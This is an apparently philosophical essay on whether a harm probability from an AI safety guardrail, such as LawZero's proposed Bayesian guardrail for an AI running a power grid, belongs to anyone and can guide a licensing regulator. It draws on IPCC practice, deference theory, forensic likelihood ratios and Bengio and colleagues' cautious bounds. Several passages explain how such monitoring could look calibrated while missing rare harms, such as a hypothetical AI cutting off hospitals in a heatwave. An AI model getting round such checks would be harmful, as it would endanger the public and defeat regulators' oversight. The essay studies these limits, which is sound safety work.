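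The idea comes from Frank Ramsey, who wrote that people arguing about what will happen if something is true add it hypothetically to what they know and argue on that basis. Sprenger also lets the supposition override what people know. We can know that a die is biased and still agree that, if it were fair, the chance of two sixes in two rolls would be 1 in 36. That would be true even if no fair die had ever existed.

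The 1.6 in 100,000 is then conditional. Anyone who supposes that one of theories A, B and C is exactly right, and on that supposition gives them priors of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, should have a credence of 1.6 in 100,000 in a fatal blackout after seeing the trial data. Developer Two can accept this, and Developer One can accept the matching statement about 1.5 in 10,000. They disagree only about which priors to use on that supposition.

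Sprenger doesn't try to settle that disagreement. Supposing that the model is true fixes the likelihoods but not the priors. People may choose the priors by their own judgement, by a mathematical rule, or by social convention when no other choice would convince everyone with an interest in the result. If Developer One chose the priors by judgement, the harm probability is still Developer One's in a weakened sense, as a credence Developer One would have in a simpler world. A prior chosen by convention gives a clearer case of a probability that belongs to nobody, because nobody need have that credence even when supposing that the model is true.

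### The least wrong theory

Olav Vassend (2018), in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, works on the same problem and illustrates it with tropical storms. Meteorologists can estimate a storm's maximum wind speed from its minimum air pressure with the formula

wind speed = α × (1010 − pressure)ⁿ + error

The justification for this formula includes physically impossible assumptions. Every choice of α and *n* therefore gives a false theory, and the ordinary rules of probability require each of these theories to have probability zero.

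Vassend objects to avoiding the problem by assigning the probability to a different statement, such as "theory A is the best on the list", because Bayes' theorem requires a likelihood. Theory A implies how probable a given voltage reading is, but the statement that it is the best on the list doesn't, since the best theory on the list may still be false.

Vassend still assigns the probability to the theory but changes what the probability means. Developer One's posterior of 0.951 for theory A becomes the probability that A is closer to the truth than B or C. How we measure closeness depends on what we want the theory for. An engineer designing a building to survive storms wants the largest error in wind speed to be as small as possible. Someone with another purpose might need the theory to be exactly right at only one pressure, and could rationally give the same theories quite different priors.

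The choice of how to measure closeness matters for the grid too. Suppose the true yearly probability of a fatal blackout is 2 in 1,000. If we measure closeness by subtraction, theory B, at 1 in 10,000, is the closest of the three. If we measure it by ratio, theory C is closest, because C is wrong by a factor of 5 and B by a factor of 20. The developers would have to choose a measure before they could say what a prior of 1% for theory C means.

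On this view, the 1.6 in 100,000 is an estimate of what the least wrong theory predicts. It averages the three theories' harm probabilities, weighting each theory by its chance of being the closest to the truth. The estimate is informative, but perhaps less so than a regulator wants, because the least wrong theory can still be badly wrong. If the true probability is 2 in 1,000 and we measure each theory's distance from it by subtraction, the least wrong theory gives a figure twenty times too low.

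Vassend argues that this account and the suppositional one are equivalent. Roughly, the theory closest to the truth is the one that would be true in the possible world most like ours in which some theory on the list is true. Niiniluoto (2021), in *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities*, thinks the intuition is basically right but the technical details need correction.

Neither account by itself makes the probability belong to nobody. Vassend allows that the probability of being closest to the truth could be one person's degree of belief or a measure of what shared evidence supports. According to Vassend, the standard arguments for updating by Bayes' theorem depend on the ordinary meaning of probability, so if that meaning changes, another rule might sometimes be better, and the program would then have to compute a different number.

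### The climate panel's likelihoods

The IPCC already publishes probabilities that are hard to attribute to anyone. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) traces two of the panel's ranges back to the studies behind them and finds that the ranges rest on different kinds of statistics.

In 2013, the panel reported that greenhouse gases had "likely" caused between 0.5 °C and 1.3 °C of warming from 1951 to 2010. It chose the smallest range, to one decimal place, that covered the results of two studies. Both studies had reported 5–95% confidence intervals, which belong to classical statistics, where a probability is a long-run frequency. If researchers used such a method many times, about 90% of their intervals would contain the true value. But it is a well-known mistake to infer that any particular interval has a 90% probability of containing it. The panel acknowledged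 that results of this kind are typically "frequentist".

The same report used Bayesian posteriors to give a likely range of 1.5 °C to 4.5 °C for climate sensitivity, the warming that would result from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The panel noted that the shape of the prior came from expert judgement in some studies, and from observations or the spread of the available climate models in others. These priors weren't necessarily the panel's own, because the panel didn't carry out the studies. Researchers in this area usually either elicit a prior from a group of experts or construct one to contain as little information as possible, and they routinely change the prior to see how much the result depends on it. Dethier therefore finds it implausible to treat the range as the panel's group credence, since the calculation didn't start from the panel's beliefs.

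In its next assessment, the panel combined frequencies and credences in a single estimate. For the warming that people had caused by 2010–2019, a Bayesian study gave 0.89–1.17 °C, a classical study 0.92–1.30 °C and a third study 0.94–1.22 °C. The panel chose 0.8–1.3 °C, which covers all three, and called it "likely", although no standard definition of probability fits that range.

The 2013 warming range was also one of the results that the panel downgraded by judgement, from "very likely" to "likely". The panel was cautious partly because such studies use climate models to estimate the pattern of warming each cause would produce, and scientists have no perfect way to allow for errors in those patterns.

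Dethier concludes that a likelihood from the panel is a score between 0 and 1 for how compatible a hypothesis is with the evidence, according to the method the authors judge best. Such a score is informative, because a hypothesis that scores 0.95 has good support whichever method produced the score. The score doesn't have to be anyone's credence. On this view, the 1.6 in 100,000 would mean that the best available method gives "a fatal blackout will happen this year" a score of 0.000016.

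The weakness of this account is that different methods can give very different scores. In the earlier example of 100 years of operation without a fatal blackout, a record this clean would have a probability of 37% if theory C were true, so a classical test wouldn't come close to rejecting C. A Bayesian who started with Developer One's priors and had only this record would give C a posterior of about 0.4%. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, and both measure how compatible theory C is with the same evidence. A regulator who didn't know which kind of number it had could make a serious mistake.

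Dethier accepts most of these limitations. We can't learn from a bare score how often we will be wrong, and in general we can't put it straight into a cost-benefit calculation. But the methods behind these scores rely on so many idealisations that we would often be unjustified anyway in treating their results as real frequencies or as the credences we ought to have. This is a good defence of the panel, which has to summarise studies that use many methods. It applies less well to LawZero's design, which is Bayesian throughout. A regulator that accepted a Bayesian analysis from one developer and a classical one from another would be in the panel's position.

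### Probabilities without an interpretation

In *No interpretation of probability*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2017) goes further and argues that the probabilities in scientific theories don't need any content. Suppose a law of physics gives a tritium atom a 50% probability of decaying within 12 years. The law can't be about somebody's degree of belief, because it could hold even if nobody had that belief. It can't be about what people rationally ought to believe either, because physics would then have established rules for reasoning as well as facts about atoms. Schwarz concludes that the probability statement is neither true nor false. Scientists use probabilities to capture a noisy pattern that no simple exact rule describes, and a probability can do this without standing for anything.

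For example, suppose that about 80% of a million coin tosses are heads, in no apparent order. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.8 on every toss is a short and useful summary. People who accept this model also commit themselves to the claim that it summarises the tosses well, considering its simplicity, how much it covers and how well it fits. This ordinary claim can be false. If exactly 70% of the tosses were heads, a model using 0.7 would be just as simple and would give that number of heads a probability of about 9 in 10,000, while the model using 0.8 would give it a probability with more than 12,000 zeros after the decimal point.

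The 0.8 therefore belongs to nobody and has no content of its own. But if you believe the model is a good summary and know nothing else relevant, you should be about 80% confident that toss 512 was heads.

This works quite well for the 1 in 10,000 in theory B. The 1.6 in 100,000 is harder because it is an average over the three theories, with weights that came from a prior, and doesn't belong to any one of them. Schwarz says that the proposal applies to likelihoods but doesn't directly cover the probabilities that statisticians compute when they estimate something from data.

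We could try treating the three theories and their weights as one large model. A regulator that accepted the figure of 1.6 in 100,000 would then be committed to the claim that the model summarises the pattern of blackouts well, though the figure itself would not be an assertion. That pattern would have about one fatal blackout in every 62,500 years of operation, so if only forty such systems ever run, there will hardly be a pattern to summarise. Schwarz makes a similar point about laws, which are less informative when they cover few cases.

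A defender could reply that good models often get their probabilities from an explanation instead of a count of past outcomes. We can trust a model of a roulette wheel before watching the wheel spin, because we know that the mechanism turns almost any ordinary range of pushes into nearly the same spread of results. Similarly, knowledge of how breakers and sensors fail might support a probability of blackouts. But it would support that probability only within one theory, and wouldn't explain why theory C should start with a weight of 1%.

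### What anybody stakes on the number

A subjectivist will object that if a probability belongs to nobody, nobody loses anything when it is wrong. Rougier and Crucifix raised the same objection to scientists who merely quote the IPCC.

The suppositional account is especially open to this objection. The usual way to measure a credence on a supposition is with a bet that both sides cancel if the supposition is false. If everyone knows that theories A, B and C are false, both sides will always cancel and neither can lose. Sprenger accepts that a posterior in an idealised model doesn't commit anyone to betting at particular odds.

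One reply is that a probability can have content even if nobody stakes anything on it. Nobody bets on the figures in a table of logarithms, but they are still reliable because anyone can check them. Stakes are useful partly because they discourage carelessness, and checking can do this too. Popper thought philosophers had paid far too much attention to belief and too little to criticism. This reply is convincing for the arithmetic behind the 1.6 in 100,000, and for much of the data. It doesn't help with the 1% prior on theory C, because there is nothing to check that figure against.

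Another reply is that people have a stake in the quality of the model rather than in the probability it produces. On Schwarz's account, scientists who put forward a model commit themselves to the claim that it is a good summary, and may have to withdraw that claim. The IPCC decides which method is best for a report, and often states how much confidence it has in the result. Developer One's engineers could likewise stake their reputations on the model being good enough for licensing without having any particular credence in a fatal blackout. This answers the objection better, but it concedes to the subjectivist that somebody has to judge the model good enough, even though nobody has to hold the probability as a degree of belief.

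### Leaving model-land

*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith 2019) explains why that judgement is so difficult. Model-land is an imaginary world in which everything is well defined and people know their models' imperfections perfectly. Probabilities there are what the statistician I. J. Good called "tautological", because they follow from the statement of the problem. On the suppositional account, the 1.6 in 100,000 is a probability of this kind. *Conditional Degree of Belief* (Sprenger 2017), an earlier version of the argument, quotes the statistician Ronald Fisher, who wrote that the hypothetical probabilities in significance tests "do not lead to any probability statements about the real world".

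Something that a model can't represent may still happen. Thompson and Smith call this a "Big Surprise" and give the example of economic models, popular with central banks, that had no financial sector. A banking collapse like the one in 2007–8 may have been impossible in those models. A Big Surprise invalidates a model's probabilities, so updating them isn't enough.

Small errors can also have large effects. A slight mistake about today's weather can ruin a forecast for next week, so forecasters run their model many times from slightly different starting points and treat the spread of results as a probability. This works if the equations are right, but if they are even slightly wrong, the probabilities can become very wrong over time, which Thompson and Smith call the "Hawkmoth Effect". This is a particular problem for the idea of a theory closest to the truth, because a theory of a complicated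 system such as a power grid could have equations very close to the truth and still give a poor probability of a blackout a year ahead.

"Escape from Model-Land" describes at least two ways out of model-land. In "weather-like" tasks, people can test a model repeatedly on new cases. In "climate-like" tasks, there are too few cases for this, so experts have to judge how the model relates to reality and state its limitations. A program may be excellent at predicting tomorrow's voltage on the grid, which is a weather-like task, but poor at predicting fatal blackouts, which is a climate-like one.

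Experts' corrections can be large. For global temperature in 2100, the IPCC gave only about a two-thirds chance to the climate models' central 90% range. Suppose experts on the grid made a correction of similar size and gave a 24% probability to events that none of the three theories allows for. Developer One's system would then stay within the regulator's limit only if the yearly probability of a fatal blackout in those circumstances was below about 3.7 in 10,000, and the program can't determine whether it is.

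Thompson and Smith add that anyone who presents a model's output as a real-world probability is implicitly judging that the model's structure is perfect. A regulator makes this judgement if the certificate gives the risk of a fatal blackout as 1.6 in 100,000 and leaves out the supposition, even if the regulator meant only to report what the computer found.

Defenders of unowned probabilities can accept much of this. Dethier cites Thompson and Smith to support the view that moving from a statistical result to a credence takes a substantial further step. Katzav, Thompson and colleagues make the criticism more strongly in *On the appropriate and inappropriate uses of probability distributions in climate projections*, but Dethier considers their argument too pessimistic.

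Sprenger replies that every kind of scientific modelling has this problem. An engineer who calculates a cannonball's path from gravity alone won't trust the answer blindly, because air resistance and the ball's shape also matter. The engineer corrects the result using experience, and people can do the same with a Bayesian probability. The comparison is fair, but the engineer can fire another ball and see where it lands, while fatal blackouts are too rare to test a prediction this way.

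Software can give some warning that conditions differ from those in its data. Thompson and Smith describe forecasting systems that show a "purple light" when users shouldn't interpret the output in the usual way, for example because the model has no data for the current conditions. A light like this could help with theory D, in which the AI system cuts off hospitals during a severe heatwave, because the program could detect that the heat exceeded anything in the trial. It wouldn't help with a danger if every measurement the program received looked normal.

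## Can a probability that no one holds guide a decision?

Expected-utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, suggests that a probability no one holds can't guide a decision. Under the theory, an agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by her own credence in that outcome, adds up the results for each option and chooses the option with the highest total. Suppose that, as with the safety filter, refusing the grid system a licence costs £1,000 and a fatal blackout costs £10 million. An official whose own credence in the blackout is 1.5 in 10,000 puts the expected cost of approval at £1,500, so she should refuse. If she used Developer One's 1.6 in 100,000 instead, the expected cost would be only £160 and she should approve. But that figure isn't her credence, so the theory gives her no more reason to use it than to use an arbitrary number.

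This objection is right about which number belongs in the formula, but it leaves open how the official should arrive at it. Most people get their credence in rain from a forecast, without looking at a pressure chart. If the official learns the program's output and, for good reasons, comes to have a credence of 1.6 in 100,000 herself, she is acting on her own credence, as the theory requires. It is difficult to say what those good reasons would be.

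### Treating something as an expert

The philosopher Haim Gaifman gave the usual definition of deference in 1988. An agent treats a source as an expert about an event if, for every number *n*,

her credence in the event, given that the source's probability for it is *n*, equals *n*

Gallow's *Local and Global Deference* distinguishes two rules for deferring to a source. Local deference means adopting the source's probability for a single claim, given what that probability is. Global deference means adopting all of the source's probabilities together, given what they all are. Gaifman found a case in which the two rules differ, and Gallow proves that it is, in effect, the only kind of case in which they do.

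The definition doesn't require the source to believe anything. You can rely on a thermometer without thinking it has an opinion about the temperature. *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2012) describes using people's beliefs the same way, as more or less reliable indicators of the facts. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) counts objective chances and a person's own evidence among the experts. For example, a tritium atom's 50% chance of decaying within 12 years can set your credence even if nobody held that credence before you. So an official isn't barred from deferring to a harm probability just because no one holds it.

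But Gaifman's equality is too strict for some sources. Suppose a program assigns an 80% probability to its own probabilities being the best available, and an official wants to adopt whichever probabilities are best. If she supposes that the program's are best, she must be certain of this under that supposition, but copying the program would make her only 80% sure of it. Dorst and colleagues therefore propose that you defer to an expert if you would prefer to make any decision using the expert's opinions instead of your own. They prove that this is equivalent to always expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours. Deference can also be limited to one subject, as when people trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas.

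This test suits a licensing decision better, because the official doesn't need to match the program's output exactly. Suppose her credence would be 3 in 100,000 whenever the program reported 1.6 in 100,000. She would approve the system with either number. But the test compares the program's probabilities only with the credences she has before seeing its output. She can also form her own credence after seeing the output, so preferring the program's number to her earlier credence doesn't commit her to using that number unaltered.

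Nor can she defer fully to both developers' programs. Gallow, in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, shows that you can't treat each of two forecasters as an expert in Gaifman's sense and also average their forecasts when they differ, unless you are certain that they will never differ. The argument assumes that she accepts any number on which the programs agree, and it starts with the lowest number that either might report. If Developer One's program reports that number, she has to adopt it exactly. Developer Two's number must be the same or higher, so the average will be too high unless she is sure that the two agree. Once she is sure of that, the same argument applies to the next lowest number, and so on upwards. A regulator that averages the programs' differing probabilities is therefore treating at least one program as less than a full expert.

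### Information and skill

The philosopher Ned Hall distinguished two reasons for deferring to someone. A friend who has read this morning's newspaper has information you lack, which makes her what Hall called a database expert. An experienced doctor who looks at the same X-ray as you is better at judging what it shows, which makes her an analyst expert. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) uses the word "guru" for an adviser whose judgement you trust completely. Roughly, you should believe what you expect the guru would believe if she also had your extra evidence.

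The distinction matters because the official may have information that the program lacks, for example that the trial took place in an unusually cool summer. She then needs the probability that the program would give if it took this into account. A program with three theories and some voltage readings may be unable to represent the weather. LawZero's Predictor might do better, since it is meant to estimate the probability of one statement given others, and those could include a statement about the summer.

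There is a strong case for treating a program as a database expert when it has processed a million voltage readings that no official will read. It is also better than any official at the arithmetic. But an analyst expert must also assign sensible probabilities to the theories before seeing the data, and the program took those probabilities from Developer One's prior. An official who defers to the program as an analyst therefore defers to the judgement that theory C should start at 1%, or to the rule that produced that figure.

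She could accept the program's likelihoods and supply the prior herself. If she gave theories A, B and C priors of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the relative likelihoods of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 would bring her own credence in harm to about 6.6 in 100,000.

### The likelihood ratio in court

Many forensic scientists recommend the same division of labour between an expert witness and a court. Suppose the police find glass on a suspect's coat that resembles glass from a broken window. The expert reports a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of this resemblance if the glass came from the window divided by its probability if the glass came from somewhere else. The court decides how probable the match was on the other evidence, and combines the two:

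odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

If the prior odds that the glass came from the window are 1 to 100 and the likelihood ratio is 1,000, the posterior odds are 10 to 1. Relying on the match is then the better choice unless wrongly relying on it would be more than ten times as bad as wrongly ignoring it.

Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at the American standards institute NIST, criticized this arrangement in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017). They argued that Bayesian decision theory covers only personal decisions, so the likelihood ratio in the formula, like the prior odds, has to be the decision maker's own, and a juror cannot use the theory to justify substituting an expert's. An expert's ratio depends on modelling choices, such as the shape of the distribution that describes how glass varies from one window to another.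 Lund and Iyer therefore wanted experts to show how much the ratio changes under different sets of reasonable assumptions, and demonstrated this with measurements of glass and computer scores for the similarity of fingerprints.

Simone Gittelson and a group of forensic scientists and statisticians replied in 2018 that Lund and Iyer were attacking a practice nobody recommends. They wrote that everyone agrees a court shouldn't accept an expert's likelihood ratio without further consideration, and that lawyers often question witnesses about how they reached it. They still regarded the ratio as the most informative summary of the evidence, as long as the expert explains its basis.

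There is also disagreement about whether to attach a range to the ratio. Franco Taroni and colleagues argued in 2016 that this is a mistake, because a probability already expresses the scientist's uncertainty and there is no true value it could differ from. That position is consistent for a scientist reporting a personal credence, but it is less helpful to a juror, who has to decide whether to adopt someone else's number and would want to know that another competent scientist could have reported 100 instead of 1,000. With a ratio of 100, the odds in the example would be only even.

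Gittelson and colleagues seem right that a court may use an expert's number, but their defence depends on the court examining it first. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, reaches a similar view from English law. He distinguishes strong deference from weak. In the strong form, which the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends, an authority's belief replaces your own reasons instead of adding to them. Ward argues that only the weak form suits a court, or any other setting where someone can publicly justify relying on experts.

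A regulator is also in such a setting, because applicants and the public can demand its reasons. Supplying its own prior wouldn't be enough, because the likelihoods also depend on judgements, such as how noisy the sensors are.

### Grounds for deference

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which she gives a probability of 10% happen about 10% of the time, and so on for her other probabilities. A long record of calibration is the best reason to adopt her next probability. For Katzav and colleagues, the gold standard for a probability forecast is a test against data that was not used to build the model. They add that the system being forecast must not change much during the forecast period, or past success may not continue.

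A record would be almost useless for the harm in the running example. Suppose a hundred grid systems run for ten years without a fatal blackout, which makes 1,000 system-years. The probability of this clean record would be 98% if each system's true yearly probability of a fatal blackout were 1.6 in 100,000, 90% if it were at the regulator's limit of 1 in 10,000, and still 37% if it were 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. So the record would hardly help the regulator distinguish a system well inside the limit from one that only just meets it. The regulator would need about 30,000 system-years for a clean record to have a probability of only 5% at the limit.

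A bad record would be much more informative. One fatal blackout in the 1,000 system-years would be about 23 times as likely with a probability of 1 in 1,000 as with one of 1.6 in 100,000. The regulator can therefore learn fairly quickly that a reassuringly low probability is wrong, but only after someone has died.

Software engineers have long faced this problem. Littlewood and Strigini examined it in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* for computers whose failure could have very serious consequences. If you start with almost no idea of a program's failure rate and then observe it for a thousand hours without a failure, you can be only about 50% confident that it will run for another thousand hours without one. Testing therefore supports claims about periods roughly as long as the test.

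LawZero's guardrail would have an advantage over a yearly licence, because it would produce a probability for every action. Suppose it approves ten million actions with an average harm probability of one in a million. Its operators should then expect about ten harms, and they could test the average by counting how many occur. But suppose 1,000 of those actions involve hospitals during heatwaves and actually have a harm probability of 1 in 1,000. They would add only one expected harm to the other ten, and a count of ten varies by about three in either direction by chance. The guardrail could look well calibrated overall and still underestimate the probability of harm in this group a thousandfold. Its operators would also learn nothing about the actions it blocked, since nobody would see whether those would have caused harm.

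Developers can also test a model on similar but more common events, such as minor outages. Such tests are worthwhile, but like the trial's voltage readings, they leave the connection with deaths untested. A model could forecast every minor outage and still be wrong about how long a hospital's batteries last.

The remaining possibility is to inspect the model itself. Katzav and colleagues accept that very well confirmed theory can sometimes replace a long record. Astronomers can trust a calculation of a planet's orbit partly because they can work out from the theory of gravity how much each simplification matters. Katzav and colleagues don't think climate science has this kind of theory for the questions that matter most. It would also be hard to claim that anyone has it for how an AI system interacts with an electricity grid. When both theory and testing are too weak, Katzav and colleagues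 would prefer scientists not to give a probability distribution. They also describe an alternative that is closer to current practice, in which experts give the best distribution they can and acknowledge that it is unreliable to an unknown extent.

Inspection more often gives grounds for trusting a number less. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, describe the software that protects the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Assessors doubted the quality of the development process, so they weakened the claim about the software's reliability by a factor of ten. They did this to allow for the possibility that the argument for the lower failure rate was wrong, not because anyone had observed the software failing at the higher rate.

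### Partial deference

An official can make the same kind of allowance explicitly. Suppose she is 99% confident that the model is adequate and accepts its 1.6 in 100,000 if it is. If the model is inadequate, she thinks the yearly probability of a fatal blackout is 1 in 100. Her credence should then be

0.99 × 0.000016 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000116

or about 1.2 in 10,000, which is above the limit. She trusts the model almost completely and should still refuse the licence.

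About 86% of this credence comes from the second product, which contains only her own judgements. That product uses up the regulator's entire limit by itself, as would the 1% that Developer One might set aside for unknown theories, so improving the model's answer would make little difference. To get a licence, the developer should spend its money on removing her doubts about the model, for instance by paying for an independent inspection, rather than on more of the same data.

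The 1.2 in 10,000 is the official's own probability, although the machine did most of the work. This answers the objection from expected-utility theory, since she now has a credence to put in the formula. But a probability that no one holds can guide her only through her confidence in the model, and someone has to actually hold that confidence. If the rule book prescribed 99% confidence in the model for every applicant, the official could calculate 1.2 in 10,000 without believing it, and we could again ask whose probability it was.

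Bloomfield and colleagues show that people easily overlook the effect of doubt. Engineers often classify a safety system by a range for its probability of failing when needed, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. An assessor may think the most likely value is 3 in 1,000, well within that range, but be quite uncertain about it. Because the value can't be below zero but could be far higher than 3 in 1,000, the uncertainty raises the average. In one of their examples, the average is 1 in 100, though the most likely value is still 3 in 1,000. A little more uncertainty would put the system in the next, worse class.

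They also ran an experiment in which 12 experts judged the safety function of a nuclear system. The experts heard a presentation, asked for more information, saw the answers to everyone's questions and then discussed their judgements. Three doubted the system so strongly that they gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that its probability of failure was below 1 in 100, but the average implied by their judgements was still about 1 in 100, because they left a 10% chance that the probability was higher.

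British regulation already required the risk from such systems to be as low as reasonably practicable. A study group that included two of the three researchers had recommended also requiring developers to make people as confident as reasonably practicable that the claim about the risk is true. Nobody had adopted this companion principle when the three researchers wrote in 2007.

### The worst case

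The official's calculation depends on the 1 in 100 that she assigned to harm if the model is inadequate. She may have little basis for it, because her doubt is precisely that she doesn't understand how the model might fail. Bloomfield and colleagues derive a limit that doesn't need this number. Suppose an expert believes with confidence 1 − *x* that the probability of failure is at most *y*. The worst possibility consistent with this belief is that the probability of failure is exactly *y* if the expert is right, and that failure is certain if the expert is wrong. The overall probability of failure is then at most

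(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*

If the official is 99% confident that the grid's yearly probability is at most 1.6 in 100,000, *x* is 0.01 and the result is about 1 in 100. This result is a hundred times the regulator's limit, and almost all of it comes from the official's 1% doubt.

The next table shows how confident she would have to be in the model's estimate of 1.6 in 100,000 for her own credence to meet the limit of 1 in 10,000. The last row is the worst case.

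| Yearly probability of harm if the model is inadequate | Confidence in the model needed to meet the limit |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 91.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.16% |
| 1 in 10 | 99.92% |
| Certain | 99.992% |

Safety engineers sometimes argue that high confidence in a strong claim makes them effectively certain of a weaker one. The formula supports this reasoning, but only when the confidence is very high. To treat a probability of failure of 1 in 1,000 as established, an expert who claims 1 in 10,000 must be 99.91% confident of that claim. For a requirement of 1 in 100,000, the confidence must exceed 99.999%. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would express so much confidence, and add that if they did, "they would not be believed by others".

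The worst case can be far too pessimistic. Developer One's posterior gives about 99.9% to theories A and B together, so Developer One is 99.9% confident that the yearly probability of harm is at most 1 in 10,000. From that statement alone, the formula gives a limit of about 1.2 in 1,000, roughly 70 times the 1.6 in 100,000 from the full calculation. The formula does not account for theory A being much safer than B, or for the probability of harm being only 1 in 100 even under theory C. A regulator that always used the worst case would refuse many systems that it had good reason to consider safe.

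If the official knew more about how the model could fail, she could use a less severe calculation. For example, if she were sure that the true probability was at most a hundred times the model's, she would need only about 95% confidence in the model. Bloomfield and colleagues mention assumptions of this kind but find them harder to defend. An engineer might justify one for a valve, whose ways of failing are well known, but would struggle to justify one for theories that nobody has thought of.

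In a follow-up paper, *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues write of "the inevitability of uncertainty" about such claims and expect expert judgement to keep an important role. The formula removes the need to judge how bad things would be if the model failed. But it still needs *x*, which the software that produced *y* can't supply, because *x* measures someone's doubt about that software and the argument for trusting it.

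### The number as evidence

The official could also treat the program's probability as an observation, rather than adopting it or mixing it with her own. Dethier recommends this approach to climate models in *Ensembles as Evidence, Not Experts*. If a model produces a warming of 2.5 °C, scientists can treat that result like an instrument reading and ask how probable it would be if the true value were 2 °C, or 3 °C. How much they learn from it depends on how well they think the model tracks the true value.

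Suppose the official knows that some grid systems are safe, with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a fatal blackout each year, and others are dangerous, with a 1 in 100 chance. Before seeing the program's output, she thinks there is a 10% chance that this system is dangerous. The program reports a number below the limit for 95% of safe systems and 5% of dangerous ones. If it reports 1.6 in 100,000 and she uses only the fact that this is below the limit, her credence that the system is dangerous falls to 0.6%, and her credence in a fatal blackout becomes about 5.9 in 100,000. She can approve the system. If the program reported a number below the limit for 20% of dangerous systems, her credence in a blackout would be about 2.3 in 10,000, and she should refuse.

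This calculation depends on how often the program passes dangerous systems, not on whether anyone believes the 1.6 in 100,000 or even whether that figure is calibrated. Researchers can investigate how often this happens by deliberately building dangerous systems in a simulator. A few hundred would be enough to distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 20%, whereas checking the harm probability directly would take tens of thousands of years. But researchers can plant only the dangers they have thought of, and the program may miss a larger share of the others.

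Dethier also argues that probabilities from models are often most useful in the middle of a longer chain of reasoning. Studies of what caused past warming, for example, rely on climate models for the pattern each cause would produce, and the models disagree. Using only the average pattern introduces an error that Dethier compares to rounding in the middle of a calculation. In tests on data with known properties, methods that kept the whole spread of the models' results were more accurate.

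The same mistake would be serious for the grid. Suppose a health ministry wants to know how likely it is that at least two of 50 identical systems will have a fatal blackout in the same year. If it uses Developer One's 1.6 in 100,000 for each system and treats the systems as independent, it gets about 3 in 10 million. But the systems aren't independent, because the same theory is true of all 50. If that is theory C, each system has a 1 in 100 chance of a fatal blackout, and the chance of at least two is about 9%. Calculating the chance under each of the three theories and then averaging by their posterior weights gives about 9.5 in 100,000, roughly 300 times the first answer. The ministry needs the weights on the theories, because it would get the wrong answer from the single harm probability even if Developer One had calculated it perfectly.

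Longer calculations also make it easier to leave out doubts about the earlier steps. Katzav and colleagues give an example from climate research. Researchers who study the effects of warming typically take their inputs from within the climate models' range and ignore what might lie outside it, despite the IPCC's doubts about that range. The ministry could do the same if it used Developer One's weights but left out the official's 1% doubt about the model. If each of the 50 systems has a 1 in 100 chance of harm when the model is inadequate, including that doubt raises the probability of two fatal blackouts in a year from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

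## Does a bound that holds for many priors still need an owner?

A developer could offer the official an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of a single probability to act on. Everyone in a wide group would have to accept this bound, whatever their priors. If the bound is within the regulator's limit, she doesn't need to decide whose prior is best.

### Agreement across reasonable priors

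Goldstein recommends this approach for scientific questions that a whole community has to settle. Researchers who only want to revise their own opinions can use their own prior. Those who want to persuade others should calculate the posterior for every prior that people in the field might reasonably hold, and may call a case "proven" if the evidence is convincing under all of these priors. Goldstein suggests doing this while planning an experiment, so that researchers can make it large enough to be decisive or discover that no feasible experiment would be.

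A credal set is a set of probability distributions used in place of a single one. For the grid system, a simple credal set contains the two developers' priors and every mixture of them. After the trial data, the harm probabilities range from 1.6 in 100,000 to 1.5 in 10,000. The top of the range is over the limit, so the case isn't proven, although every mixture with less than two-thirds of its weight on Developer Two's prior would pass. Nobody has to defend a choice of weights, as they would with linear pooling, because the credal set includes every mixture instead of selecting one.

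A second batch of data like the first would lower the top of the range to 2.7 in 100,000, and everyone whose prior is in the set should then accept the system. The official wouldn't need to know her exact prior, as long as she was sure it was one of these mixtures.

But someone has to decide which priors belong in the set. Suppose an engineer gives theory C a prior of 20% and divides the rest between A and B in the same proportions as Developer Two. After both batches, her harm probability is 4.5 in 100,000, and she agrees with the others. A colleague who starts C at 50% gets 1.4 in 10,000 and objects. Someone who is certain of C stays at 1 in 100 whatever the data, so no evidence could prove the case to everyone. To exclude the colleague, the regulator has to judge that 50% is unreasonable, which is a judgement about blackouts. Goldstein's demand that every probability come from an identifiable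 person helps a little, because the regulator can at least ask whether anyone really holds the 50%.

### The most cautious plausible theory

In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues look for a bound on the harm probability under the true theory, whichever theory that is. If every member of their committee of wise people were equally plausible, the committee could adopt the highest harm probability any member gives. The true probability couldn't be higher, because one member has the correct theory. For the grid system, this bound is 1 in 100, from theory C.

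One alarmist could then block everything, so Bengio and colleagues use the posterior to limit whose warnings count. In their simpler bound, the program multiplies each theory's posterior by its harm probability and adopts the harm probability of the theory with the largest product. That theory is C with either developer's prior. Bengio and colleagues prove that after enough independent observations, the harm probability chosen is at least as high as the true one. But this theorem doesn't give a date by which that happens either, and an AI system that acts on the grid affects what it observes next, so its observations aren't independent.

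Their main bound doesn't need independence. The program ranks the theories from most to least probable after the data and keeps a theory if

its posterior ≥ α × (its posterior + the posteriors of all the theories ranked above it)

where α is a cut-off between 0 and 1. The bound is the highest harm probability among the theories that remain. With α = 0.01, Developer One's program drops theory C, whose posterior is 0.001, and theory B sets the bound at 1 in 10,000, exactly the regulator's limit. Developer Two's program keeps C, whose posterior is 0.013, and the bound is 1 in 100. The two averages differed by a factor of nine, but these bounds differ by a factor of 100.

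| α | Bound with Developer One's prior | Bound with Developer Two's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
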